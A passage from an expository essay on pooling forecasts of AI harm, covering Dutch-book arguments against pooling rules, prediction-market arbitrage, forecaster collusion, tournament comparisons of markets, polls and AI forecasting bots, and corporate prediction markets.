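| Median | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Geometric mean of odds, one column at a time | 0.293 | 0.293 | 0.293 | 0.88 |
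| Linear pool | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1 |

Suppose the group sells a contract on each safeguard that pays $1 if that safeguard fails first. If it sets each price at its median probability, it takes in 90 cents in total. One safeguard has to fail first, so the group pays out $1 and loses 10 cents. If it instead sets each price by pooling the members' odds for that safeguard, it loses 12 cents. The linear pool avoids these losses because each member's probabilities add up to 1, so their averages do too.

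On a yes-or-no question, the median probabilities for "yes" and "no" always add up to 1 if the group has an odd number of members. Probabilities calculated from the geometric mean of the odds do so for a group of any size. The total can differ from 1 only when a question is divided into three or more parts.

### Two members and a piece of news

The linear pool has a different fault, which appears when the group learns something. Let E be the event that outside testers break a new model's safeguards, and H the event that someone uses the model in a serious attack within a year. A pessimist gives E a 0.9 chance, and H a 0.9 chance if E happens. An optimist gives both a 0.1 chance.

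The linear pool's probability for E is 0.5. The pessimist puts the chance that both E and H happen at 0.81 and the optimist puts it at 0.01, so the pool's figure is 0.41. The group's probability of H given E is therefore 0.41/0.5, or 0.82. Then the testers break the safeguards. The two members now put H at 0.9 and 0.1, and if the group averages again, it gets 0.5.

A bettor who expected this could make three bets with the group, each fair by the group's probabilities at the time. Before the test, the group pays 82 cents for a contract that pays $1 if H happens, with a refund if the safeguards hold. It also pays 16 cents for a side bet that returns 32 cents if the testers succeed. After a successful test, it sells the bettor a $1 contract on H for 50 cents.

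| Group's gain or loss | Safeguards hold | Safeguards break, attack | Safeguards break, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional bet on H | 0 | +0.18 | −0.82 |
| Side bet on E | −0.16 | +0.16 | +0.16 |
| Later sale of H | no sale | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Total | −0.16 | −0.16 | −0.16 |

Without the side bet, the group would lose 32 cents if the safeguards broke and nothing if they held. The side bet spreads the loss over both cases. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, uses three bets in the same way against a single person, who loses 2 cents.

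The figure of 0.82 gives the pessimist more weight because she expected the break. She thought it nine times as likely as the optimist did, so once it happens her opinion should count nine times as much, which gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The second average instead weights their opinions equally. The group could avoid the resulting loss by changing the weights to 90% and 10% after the test. A market of Kelly bettors who started with equal money would do this automatically, because the pessimist would win money on E and have nine tenths of the wealth when trading on H resumed.

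### What the theorems rule out

Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, survey statisticians' work on such problems. A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if the group gets the same credence whether its members each update on some evidence and then pool, or pool first and then update the result. Updating here means multiplying the probability of each possibility by how strongly the evidence favors it, then rescaling so that the total is 1. Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, work mainly with a weaker condition they call Conditionalization, which covers only evidence that rules some possibilities out, as the test result did. They point out that any group that violates it risks a Dutch book over time.

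A weighted average meets the condition only if one member has all the weight. In the test example, the average fails because the average chance of E times the average chance of H given E is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while the average chance that both happen is 0.41.

The geometric pool does meet this requirement, and is also externally Bayesian, if the group applies the pool to the complete list of possibilities. If evidence multiplies everyone's probability for some possibility by the same factor, the geometric mean changes by that factor too. In the test example, the geometric pool's probability of H given E is 0.5 both before and after the test.

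Russell and colleagues also prove that weighted geometric pools are the only continuous rules that satisfy Conditionalization and treat all possibilities alike. Conditionalization implies that the group's odds between two possibilities depend only on the members' odds between those two, because the group could learn that one or the other is true. Treating all possibilities alike means that the same function must turn the members' odds into the group's odds for every pair. Odds also multiply, so if X is twice as likely as Y, for example, and Y is three times as likely as Z, then X is six times as likely as Z. The function must therefore turn products of members' odds into products of group odds. The only continuous functions that do so multiply the members' odds, each raised to a fixed power, which makes the rule a weighted geometric pool.

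The drawback is that the group's probability for a claim depends on how the possibilities are divided up. If the two members pool only their probabilities that the testers succeed, they get 50%. If they pool over three possibilities (success followed by an attack, success without one, and failure), the group's probability of success is 37.5%, even though neither member has changed her mind about the testers. Russell and colleagues prove that no rule that satisfies Conditionalization lets the group's probability for a claim depend only on the members' probabilities for that claim, unless it makes one member a dictator.

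They also prove that, in a group of two, no rule that satisfies Conditionalization and treats the members alike can always adopt a probability that both members share. In their example, every member of a company's board gives an investment a 5/9 chance of paying off, but the geometric pool gives it 1/2 because the members have different reasons for their figure.

The choice of pooling method could matter a great deal for AI risk. Suppose three assessors each give a 12% chance of serious harm, but each fears a different route. The first puts 10% on theft of the model, the second puts 10% on misuse by customers, and the third puts 10% on the model's own errors. Each puts 1% on each of the other two routes. The geometric pool, applied to four possibilities (the three routes and no harm), gives a total chance of harm of 6.8%. An agency that buys safeguards when the chance of harm is above 8%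 would skip them, although all three assessors think they are worth buying. Most people would rather use a method that a bookie could exploit in theory than have to explain that decision.

### Pooling beliefs and values together

Board members usually disagree about what matters as well as about what is likely. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered groups that form their beliefs only from members' beliefs and their values only from members' values, then choose the option with the highest expected value. They proved that if such a group must adopt any belief that all members share, and must never pick an option when there is another that every member prefers, then its beliefs must be those of a single member. The economist Philippe Mongin reached a similar result in 1995.

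Suppose two commissioners are deciding whether to publish a model's safety tests. One is 90% sure the results will look bad and hopes they do, because that would lead to stricter rules. The other is 90% sure they will look good and hopes they do, because that would lead to looser rules. Each would dislike the opposite result just as much. Both want to publish, even at a small cost. But their average probability of a bad result is 50%, and their average values cancel out, so a commission that averages beliefs and values separately would count only the cost and vote against publishing.

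The commission may not be making a mistake, since the two agree only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the tests. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) showed that a different unanimity condition allows a group to average both beliefs and values. That solves the problem for decisions at a single moment, but averaging beliefs and then updating on new evidence generally gives a different result from updating first and then averaging. Dietrich's *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (2021) shows that, under mild conditions, a group can be rational both at a single moment and as evidence arrives only if it pools values linearly and beliefs geometrically.

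### Arbitrage in real markets

In a market, traders can profit from inconsistent prices. If exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and a contract paying a dollar on each outcome costs 30 cents, anyone can buy all three for 90 cents and collect a dollar. This buying, called arbitrage, pushes the prices up until they total a dollar. The traders' profit comes from whoever sold too cheaply.

Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, measured how well this works on Polymarket, using questions that resolved between April 2024 and April 2025. Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, so the researchers could reconstruct prices and follow each account. They looked for three kinds of inconsistency: Yes and No prices for the same outcome that didn't add up to $1, prices for all the outcomes of one question that didn't add up to $1, and conflicting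 prices on logically linked questions.

Of 17,218 outcomes, 7,051 had at least one moment when Yes and No together cost well under a dollar. Of the 1,578 questions with several outcomes, 662 had at least one moment when the outcomes' prices added up to well over or well under a dollar. These counts probably overstate the problem. The researchers worked from past trades and carried an old price forward for up to two and a half hours, then counted it as zero, so a contract that nobody had traded lately could look free.

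Traders' actual profits are better evidence. Saguillo and colleagues looked for accounts that bought or sold a matching set of contracts within about an hour.

| Type of inconsistency | Estimated profit |
|---|---|
| Yes and No on one outcome | $10.6 million |
| Several outcomes of one question | $29.0 million |
| Two linked questions | about $0.1 million |

The total profit was about $40 million, of which one account made $2 million in 4,049 transactions. Another bought both Yes and No for under 2 cents each and made almost $59,000 on a single trade. Some of this profit may be luck, since a trader who buys Yes and then waits 40 minutes to buy No takes a risk in between. The total is also small next to the $3.7 billion that people traded on the 2024 US elections.

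Linked questions were the hardest to find. The researchers used a language model to compare 46,360 pairs of election questions, then checked the candidates by hand and found 13 pairs that met their definition. In one pair, the first question was who would win the popular vote, and the second was whether that winner would also take the presidency. Traders made little money on such pairs, but that may be partly because few people had noticed the connection.

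A lab's internal market would have far fewer people looking for inconsistent prices than a public one. Hanson's automated market maker prevents inconsistency within a single question because it prices all the outcomes from one set of probabilities that adds up to 1. But two separate market makers, one for harm within a year and one for harm within two, could still give inconsistent probabilities until an employee traded to correct them.

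### Forecasters who agree on a false report

Averaged forecasts can be exploited even when the group's probabilities are coherent. A proper scoring rule rewards each forecaster for reporting honestly, but several forecasters can earn more by agreeing on what to report. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, give the example of three experts who put the chance of rain at 40%, 50% and 90%. If each earns $1 minus her squared error and reports honestly, they earn a total of $2.38 if it rains and $1.78 if it doesn't. If all three report 60%, they earn $2.52 or $1.92, which is 14 cents more in either case.

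The 14 cents is the sum of the squared distances between their forecasts and the mean, so the gain grows with the disagreement. If an agency paid the five assessors from the earlier sections up to $1,000 each under this rule, they could earn an extra $106 between them by all reporting their mean of 11.6%. The mean would be unchanged, but the agency would see five identical forecasts and have no reason to ask why one assessor had said 40%. It also could not apply its own weights to their original forecasts or find out later who had been right.

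Such a deal requires the others to compensate the 90% expert, who expects to earn 91 cents if she reports honestly and 82 cents if she reports 60%. Colleagues who happen to be on the same panel probably wouldn't bother, but a consulting firm that supplied three experts and collected their fees could easily arrange the payments.

Chun and Shachter showed in 2011 that every strictly proper scoring rule allows this kind of collusion whenever forecasters disagree, and they doubted that any payment scheme could prevent it. Neyman and Roughgarden later found a scheme that does. With two forecasters, the agency can pay each one her score minus the other's. The payments always add up to zero, so the two can't increase their total by colluding.

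Larger panels need a more complicated formula, because some members could collude against the rest. With five forecasters, each receives her own quadratic score minus 16 times the score that the average of the other four would earn, plus an adjustment that also depends only on the others' forecasts. She can't affect the last two terms, so she still does best by reporting honestly. The formula makes any coalition's total pay depend only on its average report, and changing that average always lowers the total under at least one outcome. But a forecaster's pay would depend much more on her colleagues' forecasts than on her own, which a lab might find hard to justify to its staff.

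### Gaining from an agency that doesn't bet

Companies influence which questions a regulator answers and when, even though nobody sells it contracts. Ramsey pointed out that someone with inconsistent probabilities may choose differently depending on how the options are presented, so companies could use this influence to sway an inconsistent regulator's decisions.

The three assessors each put the chance of serious harm at 12% but fear different routes. If the agency asks for the total and takes the median, it gets 12% and requires the safeguards. If it assesses theft, misuse and errors separately, the median for each is 1%, and these add up to 3%. A lab that wanted to avoid the safeguards would therefore ask for a separate assessment of each route. This is a realistic worry because the EU's Code of Practice has developers estimate the probability of each risk they identify themselves, which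 gives them a good deal of control over how finely to divide the risks. The linear pool gives 4% for each route and 12% in total, so dividing the risk doesn't change its total.

A lab can also exploit the timing of a vote. Suppose the agency with the pessimist and the optimist has said it will block a release if the chance of an attack is above 60%. The testers break the safeguards. The agency's conditional forecast now implies 82%, but the lab can reasonably argue that circumstances have changed and ask for a fresh vote. The fresh average is 50%, so the release goes ahead. A campaign group would cite the 82% instead. The agency could prevent this by saying before the test whether it will update its earlier forecast or vote again. A lab also gains if it can choose which of two departments reviews its model and they would reach different probabilities, much as the bookie gains from the married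 couple.

### Incoherence as a sign of inaccuracy

Some people would say that none of this requires a theory of betting, because incoherent probabilities are bad only in being inaccurate. On this view, an agency should fix its contradictions only to the extent that doing so improves its forecasts. Elkin and Pettigrew judge pooling rules partly by whether they serve epistemic goals such as accuracy, and partly by whether they serve practical ones.

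Correcting inconsistent probabilities improves forecasts, but often by very little. If the probabilities for n exclusive outcomes add up to s instead of 1, adding (1 − s)/n to each one lowers the total squared error by (1 − s)²/n, whichever outcome occurs. For the three medians of 0.3, which add up to 0.9, the error falls from 0.670 to 0.667, a gain too small to justify reorganizing an agency.

The inconsistency over time looks more serious by the same measure. Under the group's original probabilities, forecasting 0.5 instead of 0.82 after the test adds (0.82 − 0.5)², or about 0.10, to its expected Brier score. Those original probabilities may have been wrong, since coherent forecasts can still be inaccurate. The political prices that Le found too close to 50 cents would be just as inaccurate if Yes and No added up to a dollar.

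Correcting incoherent probabilities can also change a decision without adding any information. The three assessors' medians are 1% for each of the three routes to harm and 88% for no harm, which add up to 91%. Dividing each figure by 0.91 makes the total 100% and puts the chance of harm at 3.3%. Adding 2.25 percentage points to each figure also makes the total 100%, but puts the chance of harm at 9.75%. This second correction guarantees a lower squared error than the uncorrected figures. An agency with an 8% threshold would skip the safeguards under the first correction and buy them under the second. It would do better to ask the assessors for the total chance of harm, which all three put at 12%.

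## Head-to-head tests of accuracy

An agency's probabilities can be coherent and still be poor forecasts. Finding out which method predicts best means giving markets, polls and panels the same questions and waiting for the outcomes, which takes many people and many questions. Most of the evidence comes from one tournament. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, had five university teams compete to forecast about 500 events. These included whether world leaders would stay in power and which countries the World Health Organization would declare free of Ebola by a certain date, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

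The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania, won. It recruited thousands of volunteers, gave them gift certificates for taking part, and each season gave the top 2% the title "superforecaster". It had enough volunteers to run experiments on its own methods as well.

### Markets against polls

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports the main experiment, which involved more than 2,400 people and 261 events over two seasons. The organizers randomly assigned people to trade in a market, forecast alone, or forecast in teams of up to 15, whose members could share information but each gave their own probability. They left out the superforecasters. The traders used play money and traded with one another, as on a stock exchange, rather than with an automated market maker.

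Prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts in both seasons. The team polls beat the prices only after the organizers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good track records, and pushed the average closer to 0 or 1. Pavel Atanasov, who led the study, wrote in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction* that the polls cut errors by 10 to 20 percent. Their lead was largest at the start of long-running questions, and the two methods were roughly tied in the last few weeks before a question resolved.

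The win can't be credited to averaging alone, because the winning method also included discussion and a formula that the organizers had tuned on past data. The traders may also have had less reason to try hard. Strijbis, Bucher and Volpi note in *How accurate are forecasts on geopolitical events from human collectives?* that the organizers put great effort into the forecasting teams, even arranging meetings for them, but offered traders no financial incentive to be right. Atanasov accepts that thousands of traders with serious money at stake might do better.

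His explanation is that traders have trouble judging when they know more than other people, which they must do to bet heavily on those questions and lightly on the rest. Poll members who considered themselves experts on a topic were not reliably more accurate than those who rated their expertise lower, and in later work Atanasov found that traders often misjudged when to bet heavily. In an internal market, if a colleague who has heard a rumor is as confident as the engineer who has read the test logs, the rumor will affect the price as much as the logs.

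### Asking traders what they believe

The poll participants and the traders saw different information, so it's hard to know how much of the difference came from the method. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, avoided that problem by getting both kinds of forecast from the same people. They had 535 volunteers, whom the project had randomly assigned to a market, state a probability each time they placed an order. The data cover 113 yes-or-no questions, open for an average of 102 days, and about 37,000 completed orders.

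The researchers then compared the market's last price each day with several ways of combining the stated probabilities. They used the Brier scale that runs from 0 to 2, so the scores here are half of those they reported.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.1135 |
| Simple mean of stated beliefs | 0.1415 |
| Most recent 20% of beliefs only | 0.1245 |
| Recent beliefs, weighted by track record | 0.1085 |
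| The same, extremized | 0.1050 |
| Average of the price and the extremized beliefs | 0.1050 |

The best combination of beliefs beat the price, but only by a small gap, and chance alone would produce a gap that size about 15% of the time. Dana and colleagues compare it to the difference between always giving the right answer a probability of 67.6% and always giving it 66.3%. The last row is better evidence against relying on the price alone. Averaging the price with the combined beliefs beat the price on 85% of the questions, which is very unlikely to be luck. If the price had already contained everything the traders knew, adding their stated beliefs shouldn't have helped.

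The same people gave both forecasts at the same moment, looking at the same screen, so the difference must come from how the organizers collected and combined the answers, not from skill or information. But the traders could see the current price when they stated their beliefs, so those beliefs already included whatever they had learned from the market. A lab that closed its market and kept only the survey couldn't count on doing as well.

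Much of the simple mean's disadvantage came from old forecasts. Dropping all but the most recent fifth closed about 60% of its gap with the market price. A lab that asks all its assessors on the same day has no old forecasts to drop, so these experiments probably understate the accuracy of a one-day survey. The next improvement came from weighting forecasters by their track records, which the lab would still lack. Atanasov says that about twenty resolved questions per person were enough to make such weights useful.

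Prices were more accurate than beliefs just before a question resolved, if buyers and sellers were quoting nearly the same price. Beliefs did better relative to prices the further away resolution was and the wider the gap between buying and selling prices. The researchers estimated that the combined beliefs were more accurate than the price when resolution was more than about three months away if there was no gap, and more than about seven weeks away if the gap was 10 cents on a one-dollar contract. An internal market on AI harms would have few traders and distant resolution dates, and both would favor asking people directly.

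It isn't clear why prices did worse early on. A lack of trading partners for people with useful information doesn't seem to explain it, because accuracy didn't improve when the researchers added the beliefs of people whose orders had gone unmatched. Early prices were also too high for events that seemed moderately likely. Only about a quarter of the events priced at 41 to 50 cents in the first half of the time a question was open happened.

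The ten most active traders placed about a third of the orders, and the top 50 placed 60%. In a lab with 100 staff, an equally concentrated market would get most of its orders from about nine people.

A lab that still wants a market can copy the experiment with little extra work by having each trader enter a probability before the order goes through. Simulations suggest that collecting these probabilities only during the first 30 days of each question, when they are most useful, would give slightly more than half of the improvement over prices alone.

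### Choosing people or choosing a mechanism

By the tournament's last season, the Good Judgment Project had enough superforecasters to put some in a market and others in team polls. Atanasov and colleagues compared these groups with much larger groups of ordinary forecasters on 136 questions. The poll scores use the full weighting formula, and all scores are again half the published values.

| | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
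|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.1075 (404 people) | 0.0865 (122 people) |
| Team polls | 0.1015 (430 people) | 0.0780 (139 people) |

Using superforecasters cut the error by about a fifth in both the market and the poll. Switching from a market to a poll made a smaller difference, which could have been chance. The simple mean of the superforecasters' answers had an error of 0.083, lower than that of the ordinary teams' answers combined with the full formula. The researchers also repeatedly picked two of the ten superforecaster teams at random, 24 to 28 people in all, and the mean of their answers beat the whole ordinary crowd every time.

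These markets used Hanson's automated market maker, which helps to explain why polls no longer had a clear lead. A season earlier, the project had randomly assigned more than 1,300 people either to a market with an automated market maker or to an ordinary one in which they traded only with each other. The automated version did better over 147 questions, scoring 0.1055 against 0.1225. The ordinary market did worst on questions with fewer than 100 traders, which fits Hanson's argument about small markets. So polls won the earlier experiment partly because they were compared with a weaker market design, which a lab doesn't need to use.

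The lesson that people matter more than mechanisms has limits. The superforecasters weren't randomly assigned. Of the 107 who already had that status, 85 chose to be in polls, and superforecasters also got invitations to workshops. Atanasov and colleagues think that this gave the polls at most a small advantage. The larger problem for a lab is finding such people. The project chose the top 2% from a pool of thousands, after they had answered a hundred or more questions each season, and a 30-person safety team is too small to select from in this way.

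Polls are probably better than markets for finding a lab's best forecasters. Among ordinary forecasters, the correlation between someone's ranking in one season and the next was 0.38 in polls and 0.20 in markets, where one lucky bet can make a trader look skilled. The very top traders were an exception: they did as well as the top poll members when both joined the superforecaster teams.

A lab could instead hire outsiders with proven records, who would know much less about its models. The evidence that superforecasters beat experts with secret information is weaker than their reputation suggests. Tetlock, quoted in AI Impacts' review of the tournament, said that the project beat a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified material by 25 or 30 percent, and that superforecasters beat the project's own market of volunteers by about the same margin. The analysts' market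 therefore seems to have done about as well as one without classified information. That could mean the information was of little use for these questions, or that the market made poor use of it. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, has since said it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

### Delphi and face-to-face meetings

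Researchers have rarely tested deliberation directly against markets. Graefe and Armstrong did so in 2011, assigning 227 people to face-to-face meetings, nominal groups (in which people write down their estimates alone, discuss them and then estimate again), Delphi panels or prediction markets. Each group answered ten factual questions with percentages. The four methods did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. Delphi beat the meetings on two questions and matched them on the other eight. The markets did worse than the meetings on three questions and beat them on none.

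The participants had no special information to share, so markets had little to offer in this test. If someone had held such information, such as a worrying test result, a market might have worked better than a meeting. But Dana and colleagues cite experiments by Healy and others (2010) in which repeated polls beat markets when the information was complex and the participants were few. Most panels on AI risk fit those conditions fairly well, and a Delphi panel is similar to repeated polling.

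The team polls in the tournament are also evidence for deliberation, since team members talked before they forecast. AI Impacts quotes a finding that teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals. None of these experiments included a committee that had to agree on one number, as committees in many institutions do.

### Recent contests between forecasters and markets

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, has compared them with prices on Polymarket. Its *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* covers interest-rate decisions by four central banks. Superforecasters scored better than Polymarket on 76% of 1,756 daily forecasts, and their average error was about 15% lower. The effective sample is smaller than 1,756, because each meeting supplies many days of nearly identical forecasts.

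The company repeated the exercise for 16 US Senate races, using forecasts from the day before the November 2026 election. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports an average score of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket, assuming the Democrat would win the uncalled race in Alaska. Iowa accounts for more than a third of that gap. The Democrat won there after superforecasters gave him a 52% chance and Polymarket gave him 43%. Superforecasters were also more confident about the Democrats who won in Kansas, Ohio and Michigan. Because a strong national result for one party lifts its candidates everywhere, the superforecasters' success in these four races is closer to one correct judgment than to four.

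Good Judgment has an obvious stake in these results. A *New York Times* analysis of the same elections, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), compared markets with statistical forecasts instead. Markets were no more accurate than the forecasts for most of the race, but were more accurate near election day as the polling went stale. Dana and colleagues found the same pattern over time.

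The best recent result for markets comes from Strijbis, Bucher and Volpi, who ran a geopolitical market in 2023 and 2024 with an automated market maker and real money. Traders received 10 euros for each of three rounds, and the best of them turned this money into almost 198 euros. On about 25 similar questions, the market was more accurate than two public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, with a Brier score of 0.046 against their 0.073 (lower is better).

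Nearly nine tenths of this gap comes from six of the 24 pairs of forecasts that Strijbis and colleagues list, all about who would become president of Argentina. Four other pairs also concern elections. The remaining 14 are mostly about dangers such as a nuclear detonation in Ukraine or an armed clash over Taiwan. Leaving out a question on the US debt ceiling, because the paper is inconsistent about its outcome, the polls did slightly better on these, scoring 0.014 to the market's 0.017. None of those 13 events happened. Strijbis and colleagues warn against reading too much into the comparison, partly because the questions didn't always have the same wording or deadline. They also found that, across all 55 of their events, the market overestimated the chance of events happening by around 10%. If the same thing happened with AI harms, a lab would be paying for safeguards against a risk that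 its traders had overestimated.

Some studies have much larger samples but don't compare methods with one another. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a study of about one million resolved questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. Overall, events with a forecast of p% happened about p% of the time, though the researchers found systematic errors in some highly consequential areas. This is a lot of evidence for calibration, but calibration alone is a weak test of accuracy.

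Most of the money on public exchanges is also on subjects unlike AI risk. Sports betting makes up roughly 90% of trading on Kalshi, and sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections make up over 80% on Polymarket, according to Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026). The choice of forecasting method hardly matters in sports. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared methods on thousands of American football games, and markets had only a tiny edge over polls. Simple statistical models also came close to the markets, but they had decades of games to learn from, and no such record exists for serious harms from AI.

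### AI systems as a cheap panel

A lab can now use AI systems as its panel of forecasters instead of recruiting people. These systems can answer hundreds of questions overnight and build a track record within months, and they have improved very quickly. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) found that the best models of the time beat the Metaculus crowd across a set of 464 questions but were well behind a group of experts.

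Metaculus runs a regular contest, FutureEval, in which a team of the ten best bots competes with ten professional forecasters. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points for that summer. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that big about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Choosing the right bots mattered as much as choosing the right people had in the tournament, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

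In August, De Neufville (2026) wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI forecasting agents were close to human performance, a year after arguing that they weren't. De Neufville works with a company that makes such agents. In September, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is also open to people.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from public data series, such as economic statistics, and half from forecasting platforms. In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For the first time, one ranked above them on the platform questions, which usually need more judgment. The superforecasters had answered their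 questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones, so the institute had to adjust for difficulty. Good Judgment objects to this in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026), and adds that the superforecasters had to answer a large number of questions under severe time limits. The company has a commercial interest in the comparison, but its objection is fair. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

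A problem that matters more to a lab is that, on the platform questions, ForecastBench forecasters could see the market price, or the platform's equivalent, from ten days before their forecasts were due. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of 527 entries did worse than they would have done by copying that figure, and that none demonstrably beat it after accounting for the large number of entries. On a scale where always answering 50% earns 50, the benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have earned about 71.

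The superforecasters saw the market prices too, but they seem to have improved on them. On their 57 resolved platform questions, their Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100 (lower is better). The leading AI system, made by Cassi AI, also beat the market price in a test of that system alone.

A lab's bots would have no public price to go on when forecasting whether a particular unreleased model will cause a disaster. The baseline models are a pessimistic guide to how the bots would do, because the baselines lack the search tools and other aids that the best systems have. Still, a lab should test its bots on questions with no price to copy before it trusts them. It should also expect the bots to share mistakes that averaging can't remove, because many use the same few underlying models and read the same news.

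### What short questions leave out

Nearly all this evidence comes from questions that resolved within a year. IARPA's questions generally concerned events between a month and a year away, and AI Impacts notes that the agency chose them so that a reasonable answer would be between 10% and 90%. By contrast, four of the five assessors put the chance of serious harm from the new model at 10% or less. Atanasov and colleagues list long-term trends and rare events among the subjects that still need testing.

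Brier scores can barely separate two panels that disagree about a rare event. Suppose each release has a 1% chance of causing serious harm, and one panel always says 1% while another always says 0.1%. After 100 releases, there is a 37% chance that none has caused serious harm, in which case the panel that was wrong by a factor of ten will score better by about 0.0001. The superforecasters' lead over ordinary forecasters was more than 200 times as large, and the tournament needed years and thousands of volunteers to establish it.

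Polls do better when resolution is far off, but this trend was measured over months, and their advantage may not keep growing for a harm ten years away. Part of that advantage also came from weighting people by their track records, which a lab won't have for ten-year questions.

Dana and colleagues acknowledge that the volunteers also had no reason to shade their answers, and warn that asking people directly may work less well when they want to misreport their beliefs. The volunteers had no financial stake in the events they forecast, such as a North Korean missile launch or the fate of the Syrian government.

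## Forecasting programs in companies and governments

Unlike the tournament volunteers, employees who bet on their own company's deadlines often have a stake in the outcome, since a missed deadline can affect their bonus or their boss's opinion of them. Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, who reviewed internal markets in 2021 for the lending company Upstart, list 27 large organizations that have tried them, including Boeing and Yandex. Most used them only briefly. Several governments have also run markets or polls.

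An accurate forecast is of little use to an institution that would have done the same thing without it. Evaluating a forecasting program therefore means checking both whether its forecasts were accurate and whether they changed anyone's decisions. Researchers have studied accuracy much more often than the effect on decisions.

### Company markets against company forecasts

Hewlett-Packard's markets were among the earliest. *Information Aggregation Mechanisms* (Chen and Plott, 2002) describes twelve that HP's laboratories and the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) ran between 1996 and 1999. Eleven were about future product sales and one was about the staff's profit-sharing bonus. The organizers split a product's possible sales into eight to ten ranges and created a contract for each, which paid $1 if actual sales fell in that range. Between 7 and 26 people traded in each market,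 mostly from marketing and finance. About five recruits from the laboratories, who knew little about the products, gave the others someone to trade with. Trading lasted a week and took place at lunchtime and in the evenings, because managers didn't want it to interrupt work.

HP had an official forecast for eight of the twelve events, and the market came closer in six of those. The markets were only slightly more accurate on average, missing by about 20% compared with 22% for the official forecasts. HP's worst official forecast was 1,838 units for a product that sold 1,152, and the market's forecast was nearly the same, at 1,794.

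The markets were better at showing whether the official forecast was too high or too low. In all eight cases, they put more than half the probability on the side of the official forecast where the true figure fell. Six of the eight cases came from two rounds of trading in 1997, so together they are weaker evidence than eight independent successes, but a manager could still have used the information. The official forecast was also easy to beat, because HP used it to set quotas and pay as well as to predict sales.

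Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied three much larger programs. Google opened its market to all staff and asked mainly about company goals, such as launching a product by the end of the quarter. Ford limited trading to staff in relevant departments, who bet on weekly sales of six vehicle lines and on whether focus groups would like proposed features. Koch Industries, which makes fuels, chemicals and building materials, invited 58 selected employees to forecast the economy, commodity prices and politics, and 57 took part. (The published version (2015) doesn't name Koch.)

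| | Google, 2005–07 | Ford, 2010 | Koch, 2008–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Questions | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Average trades per person | 48 | 10 | 220 |
| Rival forecast | Ranges set by in-house experts | Official sales forecast | Ranges and thresholds set by in-house experts |
| Market's reduction in squared error | 27% | 26% | 8–9% |

Ford's forecast was the hardest to beat, since the company has long employed experts to predict sales, and few traders could see their forecasts. But the comparison covers only 13 weeks, and chance would produce a difference that large about 10% of the time. The results for Google and Koch are statistically stronger, but the rival forecasts were weaker. The organizers asked an expert to divide the possible outcomes into equally likely ranges, or to name a figure that the outcome had an even chance of exceeding, and then treated the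 answers as a forecast. Cowgill and Zitzewitz acknowledge that these experts may have put in less effort than Ford's forecasters did.

Yagudin and colleagues add that a market set up today would have to compete with much better sales and scheduling software than existed during these trials. This matters less for AI harms, because labs have no established software for forecasting them.

Intel tested a forecasting mechanism based on pari-mutuel betting, in which the winners share a pool of all the stakes. Gillen, Plott and Shum (2014), in *A Parimutuel-like Mechanism from Information Aggregation*, report that it beat Intel's official sales forecast 59% of the time. According to the journal version, *A Pari-Mutuel-Like Mechanism for Information Aggregation* (2017), it did best over short horizons and on direct sales. Cowgill and Zitzewitz count 46 combinations of product and period in the Intel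 test. If the 59% refers to those, the mechanism beat the official forecast in 27 of them, and coin flips would produce at least 27 wins about 15% of the time. A count of wins also ignores the size of the errors, so the real advantage could be larger or smaller than 59% suggests.

### Staff who expect good news

Prices in Google's internal prediction market leaned toward outcomes that were good for the company. This bias was strongest on questions about whether projects would finish on time, where employees had the most control over the result. Cowgill and Zitzewitz's estimates imply that a contract on finishing on time that traded at 50 cents was worth only about 25 cents. Prices showed no clear optimism on questions about user numbers and product quality, and on outside news they leaned toward outcomes that were bad for Google.

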